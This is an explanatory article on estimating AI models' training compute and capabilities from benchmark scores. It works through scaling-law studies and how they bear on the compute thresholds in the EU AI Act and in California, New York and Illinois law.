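# Forecasting AI model capability from benchmark trends, and what such trends can say about regulatory thresholds

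## Model series, training compute and the thresholds in law

Benchmark trends are patterns in AI models' scores on standard tests, either across models of growing size or across years. Researchers fit curves to these scores to estimate what current models can do and predict what later ones will do. Since 2025, these estimates have also been relevant to law. The European Union and California now attach duties to AI models above a certain threshold, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. All four define the threshold as an amount of training computation, and the EU adds a second criterion based on what the model can do. People outside the companies often know a model's benchmark scores but not its training computation or full abilities.

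The models in question are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers tend to release them in series, which papers often call families. The models in a series share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Meta's Llama 3 series of 2024, for example, has models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Comparing these three models shows fairly clearly what scale does, because Meta kept most other things alike, but a comparison between one of them and another company's model is much harder to interpret.

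### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation). FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

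Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the count with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the error means working backwards through the same parameters, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used, so for a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time, N is 40 billion.

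Two models of the Llama sizes fall on either side of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two thirds of the threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The larger model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

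One of the European Commission's worked examples fits the formula. As reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which matches six times the product of parameters and tokens. Another example calculates compute from hardware use. A model with 1 billion parameters trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so the Commission's figure implies that the chips ran at about half that rate. The smaller model took almost nine times as much compute as the larger one, so judging training compute by model size alone can mislead.

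Both methods need inputs that only the developer knows for certain, either the numbers of parameters and tokens or the number of chips and the hours they ran. The total also depends on which operations are counted, and this can determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

### Scaling laws, benchmarks and what confuses them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute. Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A common form is L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit E, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs. Each doubling of parameters or data reduces the loss by less than the one before.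 Compute alone does not determine the loss. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could train 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens or 7 billion parameters on 24 trillion, and the two models would generally have different losses. The fitted values also apply only to one training recipe, so better data or a better model design gives a different curve.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and researchers measure this with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions scored by the share of right answers. Scores often rise unevenly even when loss falls steadily. For example, if a task has ten stages that must all go right, a model that gets each stage right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such tasks. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Steady improvement at each stage can therefore look like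 a sudden jump on the benchmark, which a straight line through the early scores would have missed.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On a 200-question test, the score of a model with a true success rate of 96% will vary by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so a rival's score of 97% is weak evidence that the rival is better. Errors in the answer key can also put the highest achievable score below 100%. Researchers then move to a harder test, and the old trend line stops. To carry a trend across tests, some researchers estimate a latent capability, an unobserved ability that a statistical model infers from scores on many benchmarks.

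Comparisons between models are also affected by confounds, which are differences other than the one under study that change the models' scores. Developers may differ in whether they trained their models on exam-like questions. They may also differ in elicitation, the effort that goes into bringing out a model's best performance. One may test its model with a bare question, while another supplies software tools and a carefully written prompt. Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, for example on long reasoning, also affects scores but does not count as training compute. Many of these factors stay roughly constant within a series but vary across series, and most of the interesting comparisons are across series.

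### What the laws say

The AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models, and the lower one decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative line of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images from text or video from text. It describes this as the typical compute for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A model below the line may still qualify as general-purpose and one above it may not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations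 for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The higher level covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission (2025) describes this risk as specific to the most advanced models. Providers of models in this class must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent. In a separate paragraph, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

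The European text treats training compute as evidence of "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, whereas the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so the two tests can give different results. As developers spend more on their best models, more and more ordinary models will pass 10^25 while remaining far less capable than the leaders. A developer with an unusually good training method might also match the leaders using less than 10^25. The definition does not specify how close counts as a match or which scores to use. Researchers have since proposed a benchmark test to fill that gap, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published the proposal as one of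 six external studies on how to classify such models.

The drafters anticipated part of the problem by obliging the Commission, in Article 51, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made major revisions to the Act but left the threshold at 10^25. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still had that figure three days later. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

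California set its threshold ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report with each new one. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under it.

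New York's thresholds are now nearly the same as California's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test but no cost test, and it sets an effective date of January 1, 2027.

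Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's definition of a frontier model. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

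None of the three state definitions uses capability as a criterion, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all of them, whatever it can do. Capability matters only after a model has passed the compute threshold. The developer then chooses the measure, because its framework must define the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the statute's definitions, including the compute threshold, so that they still apply to frontier models. Two of the factors the department must weigh favor different measures. The first is whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them. This favors compute, which a developer plans in advance, over benchmark scores, which exist only once there is a model to test. The second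 is whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model. This favors benchmark scores, because anyone with access to a model can test it, while hardly anyone can inspect a company's training logs.

### Three inferences and two kinds of error

Arguments about benchmarks and thresholds often slide between three different inferences.

A regulator might need to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer has published neither parameters nor tokens and the model looks strong enough to have passed 10^25 FLOP. This estimate can be wrong because developers differ in compute efficiency, the amount of capability a series gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose that on some benchmark each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, and that series B scores five points higher than series A at every level of compute. A regulator who uses series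 A's trend to estimate the compute of a series B model will overestimate it by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If the model actually took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, like the 70-billion-parameter model above, the estimate will be about 2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

A second inference goes from compute to capability. Legislators rely on it when they set a threshold in operations, believing that models above it are the ones to worry about. The conclusion can be wrong even when the compute is known exactly, because 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model with a good training recipe than with a poor one, and a more capable model in 2026 than in 2023. Testing this inference requires models whose compute is on record. The inference doesn't help a regulator find out the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it.

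The last inference predicts from past scores when some model will pass a threshold. Suppose the best score is 18 points below a capability threshold and has been rising by 12 points a year. If that trend continues, a model will reach the threshold in 18 months. If the true pace could be anything from 9 to 18 points a year, it could take between one and two years. Unlike the other two inferences, this one has to assume that spending, methods and release schedules will continue much as before. It can be useful without any knowledge of compute. But predicting from scores when models will pass 10^26 FLOP takes two inferences in a row, and the result is subject to the errors of both.

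For all three, the practical question is whether the estimate falls on the right side of the line. A missed crossing occurs when a model has passed the line but the method places it below. A false alarm occurs when the method places a model above a line it has not passed. A date forecast that is too late produces a missed crossing until the predicted date, and one that is too early produces a false alarm. The size of an error in FLOP or in points matters less than how close the model is to the line. An error of a factor of three makes no practical difference at 10^23 FLOP but could put the estimate on the wrong side at 8 × 10^24.

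Any claim that a model has crossed a threshold should also specify whether it means the compute threshold or the capability definition in Article 3(64). Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the best in the world. A method that estimates its compute at below 10^25 FLOP is right about compute, but the compute rule has missed a model that meets the capability definition. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through the software that others build around them. California's legislators made a similar finding about models behind the frontier, and left the remedy to future legislation.

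The two errors have different consequences. A false alarm burdens a developer with paperwork, tests and perhaps delay. In the EU the provider can contest it, because Article 52 allows the argument that a model above 10^25 exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A missed crossing leaves a model without the assessments and reports the law intended, possibly without anyone noticing. The Commission can correct a missed crossing by designating the model, but the three states, whose definitions are purely numerical, have no such power. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, European providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or they expect it to. A developer can do this from its own training plan, but an outsider who relies on benchmark scores has to wait for a model to test, and by then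 the notification deadline may have passed.

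## One hundred open models on a common capability scale

Comparing models from different series requires a common scale for their scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built one from about 100 models, most of them open for anyone to download and test. Outsiders can rarely fit a reliable scaling law to a single series, because developers usually release only three to five models in each. Pooling many series gives far more data but requires a way to account for the differences between them. Ruan and colleagues assume that all language models share a few basic abilities, and that series differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. They call the results observational scaling laws because the method uses existing models and requires no new training.

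### From eight benchmarks to three numbers

The main table covers 77 base models from 21 series. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. Where developers had published the inputs, Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The estimates range from 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest Pythia model to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, so no model in the table is known to have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

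Each model has scores on eight benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions from many academic subjects, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. ARC-C tests school science, while HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense. XWinograd is like Winogrande but covers several languages, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

Across model series, training compute predicts these scores poorly. Qwen 7B, CodeLlama 7B and Yi 6B were each trained with between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. They scored 60%, 31% and 64% on the MMLU exam, and 32%, 34% and 16% on the HumanEval programming test. CodeLlama, which Meta trained further on code, scored lowest on MMLU and highest on HumanEval.

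To summarize the eight scores, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard way to replace many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on one test and 41, 48 and 61 on another. On a chart with one test on each axis, the three points lie close to a rising diagonal line, so a model's position along the line is enough to estimate both scores closely. To find the line, the method subtracts each test's average from the scores, then finds the weighted sum of the two results that varies most across models. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) Here both weights are about 0.7, and the models' positions along the line are about -13, -1 and 15. These positions, the first principal component, account for more than 99% of the variance, a measure of how widely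 the scores spread. The second component is the distance from the line, which accounts for the rest.

Eight benchmarks can have up to eight components, each at right angles to the earlier ones and capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the table of base models, the first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. They read the second as reasoning, because it emphasizes math and code, and the third as mainly programming.

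The 97% figure depends partly on which models are in the table. Their compute varies by a factor of nearly 50,000, and models that differ this much in scale tend to rank in the same order on almost any test. The first component would probably explain less of the variation among a handful of leading models with similar compute. But the wide range of compute also makes the scale more useful than any single benchmark. OPT 66B, for example, scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so MMLU can hardly distinguish it from much smaller models. HellaSwag, in contrast, is nearly saturated for large models. The first component rises smoothly across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

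### Compute efficiency within a series

Within each series, the capability measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = slope × log C + intercept

S is a model's position on one of the components, C is its training compute, and each series has its own slope and intercept, which together describe the series' compute efficiency. The slope is the gain in S from each tenfold increase in compute, and the intercept moves the line up or down.

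Ruan and colleagues fitted this line to the first component in 12 series, and it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each. These fits are better evidence for the larger series, such as Pythia with eight models, than for the smallest. Llama 2 and Qwen have only three models each, and a straight line will often fit three rising points well.

The fitted lines differ a great deal. The table shows four of them and the compute at which each series reaches a score of 0.5 on the first component. In these formulas, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP.

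| Series | Fitted line | Compute at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32x - 0.24 | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43x - 0.52 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52x - 0.92 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon | 0.29x - 0.44 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

At this score, Falcon needs about eight times as much compute as Qwen. Researchers have since tried to explain such gaps by the models' data and architecture. The order of the series can also change with scale. Llama 2 starts below Qwen but improves faster with compute, and if both trends continued, it would overtake Qwen at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This can't be checked because no Llama 2 model was trained with that much compute.

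### Predicting harder tasks

The next step connects the components to tasks outside the eight benchmarks. The method takes a weighted sum of a model's three components, adds a constant and calls the result P. It then converts P into a predicted score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(-P))

When P is -3, the predicted score is about 5%; at 0 it is 50%, and at 3 it is about 95%. Moving from -6 to -3 adds less than five points, while moving from -3 to 0 adds about 45. Steady improvement in P can therefore also look like a sudden jump in score, especially to a researcher with only five models.

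P has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues express it as compute in a reference series, for which they chose Llama 2. Within that series, P also follows a straight line against log C. For a word-unscrambling task, the line is P = 2.00 × log C - 6.11, again with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. A model expected to solve half of these puzzles has P = 0, which gives log C = 3.055, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the model's "Llama 2 equivalent" on this task, meaning the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, whatever compute its developer really used.

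A model can have several such equivalents, because the weights on the three components differ by task. By the published formulas, CodeLlama 34B is equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP on math problems with written-out reasoning, and to one trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on two-digit multiplication. CodeLlama 34B's actual training compute was 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Tests on held-out models

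To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. By default, they split the models at the compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. Four of the tasks came from a list of "emergent" abilities, which earlier research had described as appearing suddenly in large models. Many of the models below the default cutoff already did the two arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, which would have made the test too easy. For these tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its default value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks.

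The table gives the typical error on the stronger models, in points on a 100-point scale. (These are square roots of the published mean squared errors.)

| Task | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from the components |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The components did better on all four tasks, and on multiplication they cut the error by more than two thirds. An error of 10 points is still large if a rule depends on whether a model scores above a threshold.

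Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models would work as agents, meaning systems that take actions over many steps to complete a task, using only simpler, non-agent benchmarks. The data covered instruction-tuned models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and the researchers held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and about 6 points on AgentBoard, where the test model was GPT-4. The AgentBench result could partly be luck because there were so few test models. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on that benchmark instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. Programming ability had the largest weight in the fitted formulas for both benchmarks.

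In the most convincing test, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and four months later applied them to 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the four "emergent" tasks. They were less accurate on math problems without written-out reasoning, though still better than predictions based on compute. This is good evidence that the formulas did not simply fit quirks of the original models.

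All of these tests predict scores from other scores, which is useful to a developer or safety researcher who wants to know what a model might be able to do. A regulator applying a compute threshold needs to estimate compute from scores, and success at predicting scores does not show that those estimates would be accurate.

### One score, two amounts of compute

An invented example like the earlier one, with a series A and a more efficient series B, shows why. Suppose both have a slope of 1, with an intercept of -23.0 for series A and -22.5 for series B. To find the compute behind a score, subtract the intercept and divide by the slope:

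log C = (S - intercept) / slope

For a score of 2.0, this gives log C = 25.0 for series A, or 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the EU threshold. For series B, it gives log C = 24.5, or about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold. At a score of 2.1, a series A model is clearly above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while a series B model is still below it at 4.0 × 10^24.

At any score between 2.0 and 2.5, a series A model is above the threshold and a series B model with the same score is below it. More precise testing does not help, because the two models have the same capability. A regulator would have to know which series a model belongs to and where that series' line runs. Using series A's line for every model would raise false alarms about series B, while using series B's line would miss series A models that have crossed the threshold.

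Measurement error makes the compute estimate worse, especially in series with shallow slopes. An error of 0.1 on the first component changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama 2 and about 2.2 for Falcon, which has a shallower slope.

Real series can be much further apart than those in the invented example. The table shows what would happen if someone mistook the Llama 2 equivalent for an estimate of actual compute, a use Ruan and colleagues do not propose. It is calculated from their published scores and their formula for math problems with written-out reasoning.

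| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Llama 2 equivalent (FLOP) | Equivalent divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 0.98 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 56 |

The formula recovers the compute of a Llama 2 model almost exactly, as it should. Its estimate is about three times too high for Qwen1.5 14B and about ten times too low for BLOOM. The error for Phi-2, a factor of 56, is unusually large, and most other series follow a common pattern more closely. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by other AI models, and Ruan and colleagues point out that the compute figure for these models leaves out the computation used to generate that text.

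### Sharing information across series with Sloth

Knowing the line for the model's own series would remove much of this error, but fitting a separate slope and intercept takes at least two models, and usually more for a reliable result. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) proposes a method that can work with one. The method assumes that all series share the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts. Data from every series then help to estimate the slopes, and a single model is enough to estimate a new series' intercepts.

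Sloth treats performance as the result of a few latent skills. For each skill, the formula is:

skill = a + b1 × log N + b2 × log D + b3 × log N × log D

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each series has its own intercept a for each skill, while b1, b2 and b3 are the same for every series. The intercept captures everything else that distinguishes the series, such as data quality. The last term allows the benefit of extra data to grow or shrink with model size. To predict a benchmark score, the method takes a weighted sum of the skills and converts it to a score using a rising curve, which can start at the score a model would get by guessing.

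Maia Polo and colleagues identified three skills from 12 benchmarks in two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They called the first reasoning, because math, science and logic tests depend on it. The second, knowledge, matters mainly for tests of common sense and school science. The third, the ability to follow instructions, is based largely on a single benchmark. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, and the last one is less clear when the analysis uses four skills instead of three.

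Parameters and tokens enter the formula separately, so how a developer divides its compute between them affects skills as well as loss. In the fitted model, reasoning depends mostly on the number of parameters, whereas knowledge depends strongly on both. Maia Polo and colleagues calculated the best way to spend 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP within the range of sizes and token counts in their data. The best split was 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens for reasoning, and 2.15 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. A compute threshold would not distinguish between these two models, because they use the same amount of compute.

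Further training can also make models that started out the same differ in capability. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to respond to requests, greatly improved instruction following in the series the paper compared, but had mixed effects on reasoning. The paper therefore treats the tuned models as a separate series with its own intercepts.

### How well one model predicts its siblings

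The data covered 30 series, or 53 if the base and instruction-tuned versions count separately. For each test, Maia Polo and colleagues removed one series except for its smallest model, fitted the method to the rest and predicted the scores of the missing models. An earlier version of *Sloth* gives the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
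| One compute curve for all series | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute curve with an intercept for each series | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Sloth with two skills | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Sloth with four skills | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Most of the improvement on the first leaderboard comes from giving each series its own intercept, which reduces the error from 7.8 to 4.9 points. Adding the skills and treating parameters and tokens separately reduces it by a smaller amount. The researchers also tested a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted to predict the scores of models not yet trained, and its errors were between 5.4 and 7.3 points. The original method was designed to start from an existing model's benchmark scores, and the two methods had similar errors when compared on that problem.

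Prediction error varies widely between series, which the overall averages don't show. On the first leaderboard, Maia Polo and colleagues report an average error of 0.9 points for one series and 10.2 for another, both with four skills. They repeated the experiment with the two smallest models of each series and found broadly similar results, including one series with an error of 11.5 points, so a second model does not guarantee a good prediction. One possible reason is that some series have different slopes, as the fits by Ruan and colleagues suggest, while Sloth assumes that all series share the same slopes.

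An error of 4 points can matter when inferring compute. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, it corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in compute. Inferring compute from Sloth's skill levels is also difficult because many combinations of parameters and tokens produce the same level of a skill, and they can require very different amounts of compute.

### Assumptions, and the missing data on closed models

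Both methods assume that a developer uses a consistent training recipe across a series. If the data or training method changes between a small model and a large one, the two no longer lie on the same line. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training data. A contaminated model looks more capable than it is, so a compute estimate based on its scores will be too high. Their main tests also used fairly simple prompts and little test-time compute, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

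Ruan and colleagues left instruction tuning and other later training out of their compute figures, reasoning that it usually involves only a small fraction of the data. California's definition of a frontier model counts this training, so a model near the threshold could fall below it by their figures but above it by California's count.

The biggest gap in the data is for closed models, which regulators are most likely to care about. The data on instruction-tuned models lacks parameter counts, token counts and compute for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and all the Claude models. Token counts and compute are also missing for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, even though Mistral AI released their weights. The first step of Ruan and colleagues' method still works for all these models because it needs only benchmark scores. It can rank GPT-4 against Llama 2 and express the result as a Llama 2 equivalent. But without compute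 figures for any GPT model, the method cannot estimate the slope or intercept for the GPT series, so GPT-4's actual compute remains unknown.

The scores of closed models are harder to compare. Ruan and colleagues could test open models uniformly or take results from a common leaderboard. For GPT-4 and Claude, they could run only the programming test themselves and had to rely mostly on scores the companies had published. If a company used better prompts in its tests, its model series would appear more efficient.

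Sloth needs less information about each series, but it also depends on disclosure. Its main limitation, according to Maia Polo and colleagues, is that it usually requires data from at least one model in the series. Besides that model's scores, the method needs its parameter count and number of training tokens to set the intercept. If a closed developer published both numbers for one small model, outsiders could make a much better guess about the larger models in the series, as long as the developer had trained them all in the same way.

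## How size, data and architecture explain the scores of 92 models

Ruan and colleagues, and Maia Polo and colleagues, fitted intercepts for each model series that measure how much the series differ but don't explain why. To investigate possible reasons, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the size, training data and architecture of 92 open models and tested how well these details predict benchmark scores.

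### Predicting scores from a model's recipe

The models date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. Nearly all are public releases, but the researchers trained five small ones themselves on data that was between 0% and 100% code. All 92 are base models with the standard transformer design, and all are dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. The study included only models whose developers had published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which excludes most closed models.

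For each model, Liu and colleagues recorded architectural details, such as the number of layers and how it represents word order, and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data. Many developers had not published these shares, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and another AI model sorted the texts into the same categories. Among models with known training data, the correlation between a category's share of the output and its share of the training data was 0.92 for web text but only 0.37 for books.

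The researchers then fitted a separate predictor for each benchmark, using decision trees. A tree sorts models by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than 7 billion parameters, and predicts a similar score for all the models in the same group. The researchers fitted the trees to two thirds of the models, predicted the scores of the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every model's score. They started with only parameters and tokens, then added other features one at a time until the error stopped falling.

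The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, for six of the benchmarks. The first column of errors comes from always guessing the median score. Lambada, the only one of the six not already introduced, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | All selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
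| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Adding features beyond parameters and tokens reduced the error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark, with the largest gain on Lambada. But parameters and tokens account for most of the total reduction. On MMLU, they cut the error by more than 8 points, and all the other features together cut it by less than half a point more. Scale explains much less on HumanEval, where the remaining error is about 7 points.

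The gain from the extra features may also be somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues seem to have chosen the features using the same 92 models they report errors on. They don't mention keeping whole series together when they split the models for training and testing. Seventeen of the models belong to the Pythia series, so a predictor tested on one of them had probably been trained on several others. The errors could be larger for models from a new series.

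### Code helps with some tests and hurts on others

The share of code in the training data was one of the most important features apart from scale. Models trained on more code tended to do better on HumanEval's programming tasks and worse on language tests such as Lambada and HellaSwag. Liu and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% code is a good compromise. They also found that models whose output resembled web text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to scale mattered little, though knowing the type of normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range) and the method of tracking word order improved some predictions.

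To check the findings about data, the researchers trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes. Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% lowered the loss on HumanEval answers by 13%. It raised the loss on Lambada by only 0.6%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that random differences between training runs can change the loss by up to 4%. The runs are therefore much stronger evidence that code helps with programming than that it hurts language performance. The evidence on web text is also weak. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% to 28.0% as the share of web text rose from 30% to 90%, a difference of about seven questions out of 817.

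### Why released models cannot settle what causes a high score

A regression on released models can show that a feature goes together with high scores, but not that it causes them, because developers change many things from one model to the next. Suppose newer models tend to use a newer type of normalization and also have better training data. The effect that the trees assign to normalization may then come from the data. If every model with the new normalization also had the better data, no statistical method could separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational and that popular choices of architecture and data have changed over time.

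Developers' own reports seldom supply the missing information. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) used AI models to examine a random sample of 40 technical reports on open models, containing 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training. Only 19 of the claims came with a controlled comparison, in which the developer added or removed the new part while keeping model size, data and token count the same. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had no comparison. Only one of the 40 reports included all three of the data mix, token count and compute.

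Controlled experiments avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time, but they are expensive, so most use small models. Small size is a particular problem when comparing architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 models trained from scratch, with the same data, data order and random seed for all models within each size and token budget. It warns that differences between carefully tuned architectures can almost disappear at about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Architecture's minor role among the 92 models could therefore partly reflect their size. It also reflects the decision to include only dense transformers, which left out one of the most important architectural changes of recent years.

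The trees are also of limited use for studying legal thresholds because they work only within the range of the data, which Liu and colleagues give as roughly 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. Training a model at the top of both ranges would take about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

### Small models trained on a great deal of text

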